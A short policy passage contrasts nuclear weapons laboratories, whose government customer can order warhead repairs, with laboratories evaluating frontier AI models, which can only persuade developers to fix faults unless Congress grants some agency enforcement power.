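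When a laboratory assesses a nuclear weapon, it also reports to a customer who can act on its findings. The government owns the warheads, so if the director of Los Alamos reports that one needs repair, the government can order the work. A laboratory that finds a fault in a frontier model has to persuade the developer to fix it, unless Congress gives some other agency the power to require the fix.
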